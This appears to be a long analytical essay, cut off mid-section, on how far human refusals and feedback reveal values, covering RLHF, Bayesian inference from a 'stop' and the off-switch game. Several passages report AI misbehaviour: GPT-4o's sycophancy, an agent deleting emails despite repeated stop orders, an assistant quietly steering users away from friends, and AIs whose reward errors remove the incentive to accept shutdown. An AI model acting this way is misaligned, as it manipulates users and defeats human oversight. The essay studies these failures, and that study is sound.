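# Human feedback as evidence of values: one person's judgement and a population's

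## The question and the terms it needs

Human feedback is anything a person does that an AI system, or the company that develops it, uses to learn what the person wants, such as rating an answer, choosing between two answers, complaining, or ordering a machine to stop. Computer scientists, moral philosophers and voting theorists disagree about how much this feedback shows about what people value, and about whether a population's feedback can be as informative and prompt as one person's.

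Suppose a home assistant is clearing out a cupboard and carrying a box of old letters to the bin when the owner shouts "stop". Nobody had told the assistant what to do with letters. The owner has refused an outcome just before it happened, and the natural conclusion is that the letters matter to her.

Suppose that the developer sends an update to ten million homes, each with one user, and that the updated assistant gently discourages users from seeing their friends. It mentions the rain, proposes a quiet evening, or brings up an invitation a little too late. The developer did not intend this. A user who used to see friends four times a month now sees them 3.6 times on average. Nobody objects, because the assistant does nothing obviously wrong. The number of visits already varied between three and five from month to month, so the user is unlikely to notice one lost visit every eleven weeks.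 Across all ten million homes, four million visits are lost each month.

### Alignment and the feedback developers collect

Both cases are failures of alignment, which *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) defines as the problem of ensuring that AI systems act consistently with human intentions, preferences and norms. *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (Gabriel, 2020) divides the problem into a technical part (how to build values into a system so that it reliably acts on them) and a normative part (which values, and who chooses them). Feedback seems to avoid the need to write everything down in advance because, as Halpern and colleagues point out, people recognise acceptable behaviour far more easily than they can describe it. The owner of the letters could hardly have listed every object in the house that she would miss.

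Developers collect several kinds of human feedback. In a comparison, an annotator reads two answers to the same request and picks the better one. A rating scores a single answer, either from one to five or with a thumbs up or down. According to Lambert's *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, almost everyone trains on comparisons and keeps ratings as supplementary data. A correction points out what went wrong, as when a user replies "I said YES or NO only", an example from *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026). A report reaches the developer after the event. An interruption stops an action before it finishes, and has had less attention than the other kinds. The survey *AI Alignment* (2023) lists labels, rewards, demonstrations and comparisons as the common types, but not interruptions. In work on robots, *The Effect of Modeling Human Rationality Level on Learning Rewards*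 (2022) does treat the emergency stop as a source of information, alongside demonstrations and comparisons.

*Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites a figure of 1–3% for the share of users who volunteer feedback such as a thumbs up or down. In the ten million homes, that would be 100,000 to 300,000 people, which is plenty for a count, but they may not resemble the users who give no feedback.

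The best-known use of all this is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model towards outputs that people rated higher. Annotators first compare pairs of answers. The developer then fits a reward model, which is an estimate of a reward function: a rule that gives each outcome a number for how good it is for the people served. Last, the developer adjusts the language model so that it produces answers with high numbers, with a penalty for drifting too far from its earlier behaviour. The usual link between the comparisons and the numbers is the Bradley–Terry formula, in which r(A) and r(B) are the rewards of answers A and B:

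P(annotator picks A over B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If two answers have equal rewards, each is equally likely to be chosen. With a gap of 1, the higher-reward answer is chosen 73% of the time, and with a gap of 2, 88%. Fitting reverses the calculation and infers the gap from annotators' choices. If 80% of annotators pick A, the fitted gap is about 1.4, whether the other 20% misread the question or read it carefully and wanted something else. Halpern and colleagues describe this as treating annotators as interchangeable, with conflicting preferences as noise around one shared truth. This does little harm when the minority was careless. But when people really disagree, for example over whether an assistant should comment on someone's friendships, the fitted reward favours the majority's answer, though nobody decided that it should.

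Developers also train models on users' own reactions. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT‑4o, then a model behind ChatGPT, and one of the changes was a new reward signal built from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The updated model flattered people, validated their doubts and urged impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that users in a small trial seemed to like the model, while some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, and that the company sided with the users. It completed the release on 25 April and began to withdraw it on 28 April. An earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. OpenAI released several changes together, so it is uncertain how much the ratings contributed. Still, this is the nearest real counterpart to the ten million homes, and the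 users' approval was misleading.

### Preferences, values and elicitation

A preference is one person's ranking of one option over another in one situation, such as the owner's wish tonight to keep this box rather than lose it. A value is what a person cares about across situations. Her shout fits several values, including attachment to whoever wrote the letters, thrift, and a dislike of machines that handle private papers. Each would lead the assistant to treat the next box differently.

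Hegemann, Gordon and colleagues (2026), in *A Scale For Value Alignment In Human-AI Interaction*, give an example in which the two levels differ. An academic has declined requests for thesis extensions because she values consistency. While she is away, her email assistant follows these precedents and refuses an extension to a student with a family emergency. She would have granted it, because care for the student outweighs the rule in a case this severe. Her earlier refusals were genuine preferences, but they were too few and too alike to show how she ranks consistency against care.

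Preference elicitation means learning people's preferences by asking them, watching their choices or recording their reactions. Asking produces stated preferences, and watching produces revealed ones. An owner who has always said she does not care about old papers, but shouts when the box moves, has stated one preference and revealed a conflicting one. A developer who wants to know her true values (the values that feedback is supposed to be evidence of, however one defines "true") has to decide which to believe.

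Much alignment research overlooks the distinction. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (Smart, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) reviews 94 papers on value alignment and finds that 79% neither defined nor described values, while 82% used preferences as a stand-in for them. The sample came from papers that cite four influential works, three of which have "human preferences" or "human feedback" in the title, so the 82% partly reflects how the sample was chosen. The sampling is a less likely explanation for the missing definitions.

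### Evidence, right and timing

People who argue about refusals often treat three questions as one: whether a refusal is evidence of the person's values, whether it gives the person a right to have the AI stop, and whether it comes in time.

Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020) argue in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* that a refusal is strong evidence of what a person values. For example, someone who switches a robot off in a panic could have done nothing and chose not to. The robot should therefore halt and also infer that whatever it was about to do has a very low reward, so that it avoids the same disaster in future.

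A right to stop the machine does not depend on that inference. Suppose the owner shouts because she thinks the box holds her tax records. Her shout is then poor evidence of whether she values the letters, but the assistant should still put the box down because they are hers. Or suppose a visitor shouts because he recognises his own handwriting. He has shown that he cares about the letters, but whether to keep them is not his decision. Gabriel describes rights as claims by individuals against collectives "that resist aggregation", meaning that benefits to other people do not simply add up until they outweigh the claim. Evidence differs from rights in this respect because other evidence can outweigh it.

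Timing can fail even when nobody doubts the evidence of what a person wants or her right to decide. In February 2026 Summer Yue, an AI director at Meta, asked OpenClaw, an AI agent, to suggest emails to delete and to do nothing until she approved. Her inbox was so large that the software condensed its record of the conversation and lost the instruction to wait. In the account that Willison (2026) reproduced on his weblog, she typed "Do not do that" from her phone, then two more orders to stop over the next two minutes, while the agent went on deleting. The inbox was hers and her orders were clear, but the agent stopped only when she ran to the computer and killed its processes, according to IBTimes UK's *Meta AI Director Runs to Mac Mini Like She's 'Defusing a Bomb'*.

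In the ten million homes, the right is about as clear as it was for Yue, since few people would give a machine any say over their friendships. But in those homes there is no refusal.

### Two opposed theses

One side of the dispute over preference elicitation holds that an individual can reveal values by refusing a harm, while a population cannot do so in time. The argument needs four premises:

1. A person can see some harms coming and refuse them before they are complete.
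2. Such a refusal is evidence of the person's values, and not merely of a passing preference.
3. A population cannot refuse anything until someone has chosen an aggregation rule, a procedure that turns many people's preferences or judgements into one decision.
4. To notice a harm across a population, gather the objections and apply the rule takes longer than the harm does.

The need for a rule is the philosophical core of this position. *A problem shared by many different alignment targets*, an essay on powerful AI that would take its goals from all of humanity, contrasts a population with one person. If a developer misreads one person, that person already exists and can object. Billions of people who disagree, including about how to settle disagreements, have no collective view until a designer supplies a rule for combining their views, and different rules produce different results. The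 essay concerns a far more powerful machine than a home assistant whose maker can withdraw an update, so its conclusion does not automatically apply to such an assistant.

The premise about delay is empirical, and the GPT‑4o case counts against a simple version of it, because OpenAI had recognised the fault by the second day after completing the release. But that fault was flattery, which is visible in a single reply, unlike a slow decline in visits to friends.

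Complaints in ordinary chats give some idea of what one refusal reveals. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had language models revise their replies with and without seeing the user's complaint. A large model resolved the complaint in 89% of cases when it had seen it and 70% when it had not; for a small model the figures were 53% and 26%. Some of that gain is unsurprising, since a model can more easily answer a complaint it has read. An AI filter also judged that only 47.9% of the complaints should apply to every user who asked the same question. Others were personal, like that of a user who asked for a pasta recipe and afterwards wanted it vegan. This by-product of the study matters more for the step from one person to many, because good evidence about one person may be no evidence about others.

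The opposing thesis holds that an individual's refusal is a poor guide to values, and that collective judgement corrects it. It is more than a denial of the first, and both could be false together, if refusals were weak evidence and populations were also too slow to improve on them. Its premises are:

1. A refusal records a preference at one moment, and people often prefer things that they would reject with better information or more time.
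2. People can refuse only what they can see, and many harms are slow, small or fall on somebody else.
3. Errors differ from person to person, so pooling many judgements cancels a good part of them.
4. A population can judge in advance, by survey, vote or deliberation, and need not wait for the harm.

Much of the case against momentary preferences comes from Gabriel, who argues that people want things that harm them, hold preferences about how others should live, and lower their wants to fit a life of deprivation. *Learning through Discernment* (2026), which covers systems that learn on the job, supports the point about visibility. It recommends trusting a user's verdict only when the user can check the result, and notes that some bad outcomes surface later, as a returned item or a cancelled booking. The lost visits also surface later, and only in pooled records, if somebody counts visits.

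Pooling judgements is the weakest part of the position. If each person's judgement is off by a random amount, independent of everyone else's, the error of the average shrinks with the square root of the number of people, so averaging ten million judgements cuts the error to about one three-thousandth of a single person's. But averaging does not reduce an error that everyone shares. A fondness for being agreed with is probably a shared error, so a larger trial of GPT‑4o might only have made OpenAI more confident in the wrong answer.

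## What a person's "stop" tells an AI, and what it leaves open

To learn values from refusals, an AI needs a way to infer what a person cares about from her shout. Jeon and colleagues offer one, which they call reward-rational implicit choice. They treat whatever a person does to a robot as a choice from a set of options, made roughly in line with what she wants. The set is often implicit. An annotator who compares two answers sees both on the screen, but nobody hands the owner of the letters a list of options such as "shout" and "keep quiet".

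### From a shout to a probability

The robot first works out what else the person could have done. The owner can shout or keep quiet.

The robot then matches each of the owner's options with a course of events, because it cannot judge how good a shout is but can judge how good it would be for the letters to end up in the bin. If she keeps quiet, the robot carries on and throws the letters away. If she shouts, it stands still from that moment, holding the box. Her shout therefore counts as choosing the future in which the robot halts over the one in which it carries on.

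People sometimes pick the worse option, so the robot also needs a model of their mistakes. Jeon and colleagues assume that the person is Boltzmann-rational, which means that she chooses better options more often, but not always. The chance of a stop is then

P(stop) = 1 / (1 + e^−β(r(halt) − r(continue)))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula with an added parameter, β, for how reliable the person is. At β = 0 she shouts half the time whatever is happening, and at a very high β she shouts whenever halting is better and never otherwise. Jeon and colleagues derive the formula as the description that assumes the least about someone whose choices fall short of the best by a fixed amount on average.

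Last comes Bayes' rule, which turns the chance of a shout given her values into the chance of her values given a shout:

P(treasures letters | stop) = P(stop | treasures letters) × P(treasures letters) / P(stop)

Suppose halting is worth 0 to the owner. Throwing the letters out is worth −4 if she treasures them and +1 if she does not, because it leaves her with a tidier cupboard. Before the shout, the assistant puts the chance that she treasures them at 20%, so among 1,000 such owners, 200 treasure their letters and 800 do not. With a reliability of 1, owners who treasure their letters shout 98% of the time, and the others shout 27% of the time by mistake. That makes 196 shouts from the first group and 215 from the second, so there is about a 48% chance that an owner who shouts treasures her letters.

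With a reliability of 0.1, the two kinds of owner shout 60% and 48% of the time, and a shout raises the chance only to about 24%. With a reliability of 5, mistaken shouts almost disappear and a shout raises the chance to 97%. Most of the difference comes from the drop in mistaken shouts, so a shout is strong evidence when it comes from someone who seldom shouts without cause. Experiments are needed to find out how reliable people's refusals are in practice.

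Several stops give stronger evidence than one. Jeon and colleagues multiply the probabilities, assuming that each piece of feedback is independent once the person's values are fixed. If the owner stops the assistant again a month later over a similar box, the 48% becomes 77%. About six stops at a reliability of 0.1 provide as much evidence as one at a reliability of 1. But three shouts in one fright over the same box should count as little more than one, because whatever caused the first probably caused the others.

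The same calculation applies when the owner keeps quiet. Of the 588 owners who say nothing, fewer than four treasure their letters, so silence cuts the chance that an owner treasures hers from 20% to 0.6%. In this example, silence is much stronger evidence than a shout. That is reasonable if the owner is watching and knows what is in the box. If she is at work, her silence shows nothing, and an assistant that counted it would confidently throw out treasured letters. Jeon and colleagues warn of this risk with implicit options, which the robot does not observe and may get wrong. In the ten million homes where the assistant discourages visits to friends, an AI that learned this way would treat each lost visit as approved, although no user knew there was anything to object to.

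### What the shout leaves open

The shout contains very little information about how bad the outcome was. Suppose losing the letters would be worth −40 instead of −4 to an owner who treasures them. She would then shout practically every time instead of 98% of the time, and the assistant's estimate would move from 47.7% to 48.2%. Once an outcome is bad enough that almost anyone would object, making it ten times worse hardly changes the chance of an objection. When someone switches a robot off in a panic, the choice of "off" over doing nothing is evidence that the robot's plan has a low reward, but not that it has the "tragically low reward" Jeon and colleagues would have the robot infer. Evidence for that has to come from elsewhere, perhaps from the panic itself or from what the robot already knew about the disaster.

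The shout also doesn't show which feature of the outcome the owner refused. Jeon and colleagues illustrate this with a robot crossing a room, where the person may care about keeping it off the rug, about dirt and about reaching the far side. If the person never errs, one comparison rules out only half of the possible combinations of these concerns. For the letters, suppose the assistant starts with four hypotheses: the owner treasures the letters (20%), she dislikes machines handling private papers (10%), she thinks the box holds her tax records (10%), or she has no objection (60%). If each of the three objections makes carrying on worth −4 to her, the probabilities after the shout are 35%, 18%, 18% and 29%. All three objections have become more likely, but treasuring the letters is still exactly twice as likely as either of the others, so the assistant's view of which objection she has comes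 entirely from its starting assumptions.

Real interruptions have at least as many causes. Guo, Arangarajan and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling Distinct Human Interaction in Web Agents*, recorded 20 people who each did 20 web tasks with an AI agent, and asked why they had stepped in. Some stepped in because the agent had clicked on the wrong thing or was repeating the same steps, and others because it had ignored a condition such as a price limit. Some took over before anything had gone wrong, to prevent a mistake they might not be able to undo, particularly on tasks where earlier errors had forced them to start again. A precautionary stop is evidence of how much the person trusts the agent, and she may not object to what it was trying to do. With voice assistants, an interruption may not even be a refusal. *IHBench* (2026), a test of how such assistants recover from interruptions, has categories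 that include impatience, a change of subject, users correcting something they said earlier, and a murmured "mm-hm". Only one category, in which the user resists a claim or a request, resembles the owner's shout.

Her "stop" also leaves open what she wanted instead. The calculation compares putting the letters in the bin with standing in the hall holding the box, and she presumably wants neither. She may want the letters back in the cupboard, in her study, or sorted. Jeon and colleagues suggest that an AI could learn from the type of feedback a person chooses. Since the owner could have said "put them in the study" and did not, stopping was perhaps the more fitting response. This inference is plausible when a person has time to choose her words, but if she has one second before the box tips into the bin, she will use the shortest word available, whatever she wants done afterwards.

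Among programmers, bare interruptions are much rarer than feedback with some content. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) collected almost 18,000 sessions in which software developers worked with coding agents. In the Claude Code sessions, users interrupted the agent in 4.5% of turns, but after about 46% of prompts they responded to its work with a correction, a rejection or a report that something had failed. When the researchers read the 50 sessions with the lowest success ratings, one of the most common patterns was an interruption that ended the session before the agent had produced anything useful. Nobody can tell from such a record what the developer wanted. Sometimes the person could not have said either. Guo and colleagues' participants often had not specified a preference, such as which brand of toothpaste to buy, until they saw the agent going for the wrong one.

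How the assistant applies the refusal to other cases depends on how it describes the outcome. If it learns a low reward for discarding letters, it will keep old letters from the bank and throw out photographs. If it learns a low reward for discarding things from the owner's past, it will keep the photographs and throw out the bank letters. Her shout fits both descriptions, and so would a second shout over another box of love letters, but her reaction to a box of photographs would show which one is right. Jeon and colleagues propose that a robot choose its next question by how much it expects to learn from the answer. In their simulations, demonstrations taught the robot most at the start, and comparisons became more useful later. A home assistant could similarly ask the owner what was wrong.

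### Values and ways of choosing

All these gaps remain even when the AI knows how the person chooses. In the worked example, the assistant assumed that the owner tends towards what is better for her, and it knew how reliably she does so. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They split a person into a reward function, which represents what she values, and a "planner", which is everything that turns her values into actions, including her biases, lapses and bad habits. Running the planner on the reward function produces her behaviour. An observer sees only that behaviour and has to infer both parts from it.

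*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* makes the generous assumption that the observer knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation. It proves that, for any behaviour and any reward function, some planner turns that reward function into that behaviour. The proof takes one line, because a planner may ignore the reward function and just produce the behaviour. The owner's shout is therefore consistent with any values, given a suitable account of how she chooses.

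| Reading of the shout | What the owner values | How she chooses | What would serve her values |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Keeping the letters | Usually picks what is better for her | Keep the letters |
| Reversed | Being rid of the letters | Usually picks what is worse for her | Throw them out, whatever she shouts |
| Empty | Nothing | Shouts when a machine carries off a box like this one | Nothing in particular |

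With the details filled in, all three readings predict the same shout and the same behaviour for the rest of her life. This makes the problem worse than the ambiguities researchers already knew about. Doubling every reward, or adding ten to each, doesn't change which option is better, and we can learn how someone would act in a new setting by watching her there. But no amount of watching can distinguish an owner who wants her letters from one who wants them gone but always acts against that wish. A wrong guess can leave an AI far short of the best it could have done. Armstrong and Mindermann draw on an earlier result by Everitt and colleagues about corrupted reward signals, which shows that whatever an AI does, its shortfall under some reward function is at least half the worst possible.

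An observer who prefers the simplest explanation still can't rule out the reversed and empty readings, even though they seem absurd. Armstrong and Mindermann show this with the standard formal measure of simplicity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description. The reversed reading is the ordinary one with a minus sign in front of both the values and the planner, so its program is only a few symbols longer. The empty reading contains the behaviour and hardly anything else, so its program is about as short as any that reproduces the behaviour can be. A realistic account of the owner is probably longer, because it has to record which of her choices are mistakes and how large each mistake is, and the behaviour alone doesn't show which choices are mistakes. In one experiment they cite, irrelevant digits from people's social security numbers changed how much they would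 pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of those shoppers would need a separate figure for the effect on each product.

Given a programming language in which a few basic operations are short, Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the empty reading is close to the shortest possible, and that the reversed reading is about as long as the realistic account it copies. They only conjecture that the realistic account is longer than the empty reading, and this is open to doubt. If people's behaviour really does come from values and a flawed planner, a program with those two parts may be the shortest way to generate it. Similarly, the history of the universe could be written out event by event, but the laws of physics and a starting state are presumably shorter, and simplicity is still considered useful in physics. This objection works fairly well against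 the empty reading but less well against the reversed one, which copies the realistic account whole. A strict preference for brevity would still favour the realistic account by the length of two minus signs, but that small advantage depends on the programming language, and a language built around minimisation could favour the reversed reading instead.

Opposite values can also explain the same action without either explanation being absurd. In another example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. She holds a full house, which loses only if Bob has the two remaining tens, and he has been betting confidently. She calls. Perhaps she wants money and has worked out from the cards that Bob is unlikely to hold the tens. Or perhaps she wants to charm Bob by letting him win a large pot, and takes his confidence as a sign that he has them. The two motives are exact opposites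 in this hand, but either would lead a sane Alice to call. Someone who could see whether she was estimating her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner would know which motive she had. So evidence about how a person reached a decision can help where the decision alone does not, though the observer must still interpret her thinking correctly. Watching Alice play a hand in which she knew Bob's cards would also help, but only if the observer assumes she acts sensibly on what she knows.

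Milder forms of the problem remain even when the way a person chooses is fixed. According to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026), an observer who knows how the person chooses, how the world responds and how much she discounts the future can still infer her reward function from her behaviour only up to a term that depends on her situation. Changing that term amounts to moving reward from one moment to another. For example, one owner may hate the act of throwing letters away, while another may not mind the act but be just as unhappy the next day, when the letters are gone. Both shout, but the difference matters if the assistant can scan the letters first, because copies might console the second owner and not the first.

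Beliefs raise a similar problem. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes how economists try to infer a person's rewards, beliefs and patience together, and explains that more than one combination fits the same behaviour unless the researcher adds restrictions. For a player serving in a match, a researcher can reasonably set the value of a win at 1 and a loss at 0, then use the serves to infer what the player believes. Nobody can set the value of the letters that way, so a "stop" from an owner who treasures them looks the same as one from an owner who thinks they are tax records.

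People also overlook things. Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, models each comparison as the real difference in value, multiplied by the person's attention, plus a default tendency towards one side. An even split may mean that two options are equally good, or that one is far better in a way few people notice. Stops are ambiguous in the same way. An owner who shouts on 73% of occasions might have a mild objection and a reliability of 1, or an objection ten times as strong and a reliability of 0.1. Xing proves that comparisons alone cannot separate value, attention and defaults, so collecting more comparisons or training a larger reward model does not help.

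Uneven attention can reverse a ranking. Suppose annotators compare three answers, 100 times for each pair, and pick A over B 60 times, A over C 60 times and B over C 88 times. A is the best answer and beats both others. But B has 128 total wins (40 against A and 88 against C) and A has 120, so the Bradley–Terry formula gives B the higher reward. In Xing's example, this happens because C's flaws are easier to see beside B than beside A. Votes from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two AI models, contain more circular patterns of this sort than chance would produce.

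The problem becomes more serious when the AI can change the behaviour it is learning from. Armstrong and Mindermann consider an AI that can push a person into acting differently. Her new behaviour fits two readings equally well. She may be choosing well and now want different things, or her values may be the same and the AI has overridden them. In the ten million homes, a user who now sees friends 3.6 times a month may have come to enjoy quiet evenings, or the assistant may have steered her away from something she still wants. The count of visits is the same in both cases. An AI that tries to maximise its estimate of her reward also has an incentive to interfere. Even if it gives only a small probability to her new wants being genuine, changing her can increase the expected reward if those wants are very easy to satisfy.

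### The assumptions people share

An obvious objection is that people infer each other's values from behaviour every day, which the theorem rules out. A neighbour who heard the shout and saw the box would conclude that the owner wanted her letters, and would usually be right. Armstrong and Mindermann reply that the theorem applies to neighbours too. People manage because they share "normative assumptions" about which values are likely and what counts as roughly rational, and they did not get these assumptions from observing behaviour. The neighbour assumes that people seldom aim at their own unhappiness and that an alarmed voice means something is going wrong. He never considers the reversed reading, though he has no evidence against it.

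People's assumptions probably match because their minds are similar. Someone can interpret a shout by imagining what would make them shout that way. This works best for familiar situations and similar people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a 1984 study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways, and another in which people disagreed about the rational choice between gambles and sometimes changed their minds after hearing an argument.

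Anyone who accepts the ordinary assumptions can again treat the shout as evidence and keep the 48% figure. But part of that figure then comes from the assumptions, which an AI gets from its developer. The developer may not have to supply much. In a later post, *normative assumptions need not be complex*, Armstrong argues that fairly simple assumptions can be enough to pick out a reasonable reward function.

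A system trained on human writing may acquire many of these assumptions without anybody listing them. In novels, diaries and advice columns, people often explain what someone did by what she wanted. Writing is itself behaviour, so the theorem applies to it too, and a reader could still take every sentence to mean its opposite. A developer can rule out that reading by assuming that people's everyday descriptions of one another are roughly right. Each such description then serves as an example of behaviour labelled with the values behind it.

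Liu, Geng and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Assume People are More Rational than We Really are*, tested how closely language models match people in inferring preferences from choices. They used an earlier psychology experiment in which participants ranked 47 choices between sets of sweets by how strongly each suggested a liking for one particular sweet. For example, taking that sweet and giving up two others suggests a liking more strongly than taking it when nothing else is on offer. When GPT‑4o reasoned step by step, its ranking correlated at 0.97 with the human one. A much smaller model, Llama‑3‑8B, reached 0.66. The models date from early 2024, and since agreement rose with capability, current models probably do at least as well.

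In a second version, the choices were between electric shocks, which is closer to refusing a harm. GPT‑4o's correlation with people fell to 0.87, and people departed further from the standard rational model. Choosing a single shock over two others reveals little, since almost anyone would prefer fewer shocks. Inferring preferences from what people avoid seems to be harder for both GPT‑4o and people.

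A model can also agree with people and still be wrong about them. Liu and colleagues asked models to predict what people would choose in thousands of pairs of gambles. GPT‑4o's predictions had a correlation of 0.94 with always taking the gamble that pays more on average, while people's actual choices had a correlation of only 0.48. Earlier psychology experiments had found that people also overestimate how rationally others choose, so a model that learns to interpret behaviour from human writing may learn the same mistake. In the letters example, this would mean assuming a reliability of 1 when the truth was 0.1, and moving to 48% when 24% was justified. In work from January 2026, Bini, Cong and colleagues gave language models a large set of experiments originally designed to expose human biases. On questions of preference, larger and more advanced models answered more as people do, but on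 questions of belief they often gave the rational answer. These were the models' own decisions, not their readings of other people, so they give only an indirect hint that the error could persist because such models may reproduce human tastes more easily than human errors.

Robot researchers have begun to use language models to predict how a person with a given goal would act, which behaviour alone does not reveal. In *Structured LLM Reasoning for Zero-Shot Human--Robot Coordination Under Hidden Goals* (2026), a person and a robot build something together while looking at it from different sides, and only the person knows how it should look from her side. For each goal she might have, a language model generates the moves that a person with that goal would plausibly make. The robot compares these with what she places, removes and says, and updates its beliefs about her goal. This is the Bayesian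 calculation from the letters example, with a language model in place of the Boltzmann formula. The list of possible goals must still be set beforehand, and the robot cannot infer a goal that is missing from it.

Predicting refusals is easier than understanding them. Guo and colleagues trained language models to predict when a user would step in, which improved accuracy by 61–63% over the untrained versions, and users rated agents that could do this 36.8% more useful. But the ordinary, reversed and empty readings of the owner all predict the same shout, so a model could predict her refusals perfectly and still have her values backwards. This hardly matters for routine tasks, because an agent that avoids what she would stop does most of what she wants, but it does matter when the agent acts where she cannot see or starts to influence what she objects to.

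A language model trained on human writing would very probably dismiss the reversed and empty readings, as the neighbour does. A large model could resolve most of Don-Yehiya and colleagues' chat complaints unseen, which suggests that such models already share many ordinary assumptions about what people want. Those assumptions are less useful for working out whether this owner treasures her letters or took them for tax records. Human writing describes what owners generally care about, so it can improve the assistant's starting estimate of 20%, but the assistant would have to put the box down and ask to find out which kind of owner she is.

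## When an AI should trust the "stop" over its own estimate

Putting the box down and asking takes a little of the owner's time, and an assistant with a good estimate of her wishes could spare her the question. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) shows when a robot serves a person better by leaving the decision to her. The robot's only goal is to do what is valuable for her, but it is unsure what that is.

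### The off-switch game

The robot moves first. It can act without giving the person a chance to intervene, switch itself off, or tell her what it proposes and wait for her to let it go ahead or switch it off. The action is worth U to her, and switching off is worth 0. She knows U, although she could not have written her values down in advance. The robot has only a probability for each value U might take.

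| Robot's move | Payoff if she would switch it off | Payoff if she would let it go ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once | U | U |
| Propose and wait | 0 | U |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 |

Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is then worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1 on average. If the robot waits and the person never makes mistakes, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad. Waiting therefore avoids the expected loss of 0.3 × 20 = 6 and is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7 on average.

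According to Theorem 1 of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, waiting for a person who never errs is never worse than the other two moves, and it is strictly better whenever the robot thinks the action could be either good or bad. They compare this with a standard result in decision theory, that free information never has a negative expected value. A surgeon who can order a free and harmless test before operating loses nothing by ordering it, because she can still operate whatever the result, and she gains if some result would change her mind. The person's decision is a test of this kind, and the robot learns from it whether U is positive or negative.

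The argument depends on her decision following U. If lightning struck the off switch half the time, waiting would be worth 0.5, which is less than acting at once. Random interruptions cannot make waiting better than the better of the other two moves, since they are as likely to block a good action as a bad one.

### When the person makes mistakes

Now suppose the person makes the wrong choice with probability e, whether the action is good or bad. She allows a good action with probability 1 − e and a bad one with probability e:

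value of waiting = 0.7 × 10 × (1 − e) − 0.3 × 20 × e = 7 − 13e

This is greater than 1 as long as e is below 6/13, or about 0.46, so she only has to be slightly more accurate than a coin toss. The robot can tolerate so many mistakes because its own estimate is of little use. The action is worth only 1 on average, but it could turn out to be worth 10 or −20. If the robot is more confident that the action is good, it should tolerate fewer mistakes.

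| Chance that the action is good | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting for a perfect judge | Error rate at which waiting stops paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 90% | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 99% | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |

Corollary 1 covers a robot that is certain of U. If the person is perfectly rational, she does what the robot would have done anyway, so waiting makes no difference. If she makes any mistakes, waiting is worse. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool alone. The car's task is clear, and the toddler could not recognise a driving fault or respond sensibly to one, so it would be irresponsible to give the child an off switch.

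People probably make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. To allow for this, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use the Boltzmann formula, but their β divides U instead of multiplying it as in reward-rational choice. A β of 0 therefore means a perfectly rational person, and an infinite β means a random one. A reliability of 0.1 in the letters example corresponds to a β of 10 here. In the worked case, someone with that reliability would block 27% of good actions and allow 12% of bad ones, and waiting for her decision would be worth 4.4. Waiting stops being worthwhile only at a reliability of about 0.01, when her choices are almost random.

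With the letters, the assistant has even less to lose by waiting. It puts a 20% chance on a loss of 4 and an 80% chance on a gain of 1, so throwing them out is worth 0 on average. Waiting is worth 0.57 if the owner's reliability is 1 and 0.10 if it is 0.1, and it is worth more than 0 as long as she does better than chance.

If the robot's beliefs about U follow a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the trade-off takes a simple form (Theorem 2):

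gain from waiting = σ² × (average rise in her chance of allowing the action per unit of U) − |μ| × (chance that she overrules the robot)

The subtracted term is what the robot would lose if she overruled it at random. The other term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decision depends on what the action is worth to her.

### Confidence and error

Making an AI as uncertain as possible makes it less useful. In simulations by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence it had. A robot that is too uncertain can't tell which action is worth proposing, and the loss in usefulness grows with the number of actions it has to choose from.

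A well-calibrated AI becomes less uncertain about a person's values as it gathers evidence. Once it had learned all it could about her, it would have little reason to defer to her. If it had learned her values correctly, acting without deferring might even benefit her. *The Veto Variable* (2026) summarises a result by Milli and colleagues, who found that when people make mistakes, an agent that acts on their underlying preferences can serve them better than one that follows their literal orders.

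An AI that is confident and wrong is dangerous because it will take her "stop" for one of her mistakes. In *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, Carey (2017) constructs cases in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes the AI's incentive to follow a shutdown command. (CIRL, or cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, is a family of models in which a robot pursues a person's goals while learning what they are.) Something similar would happen with the letters if the assistant started with a 0% chance, instead of 20%, that the owner treasured them. Bayes' rule multiplies that zero by the evidence, so the probability would still be zero after a hundred shouts. Carey concludes that developers should look for systems that obey shutdown commands under weaker assumptions, such as the correctness of one small verified module.

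Even an AI with sensible doubts may have no reason to wait. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, points out that it may not value learning, or may value it but not be certain that waiting would teach it what people actually prefer. The comparison with free information also no longer holds if asking has a downside, an assumption that Freedman and Gleave's *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (2022) examines. In the worked case, if each question annoyed the person by 6 points, waiting for even a perfect judge would be no better than acting at once.

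### Uneven mistakes and options people cannot compare

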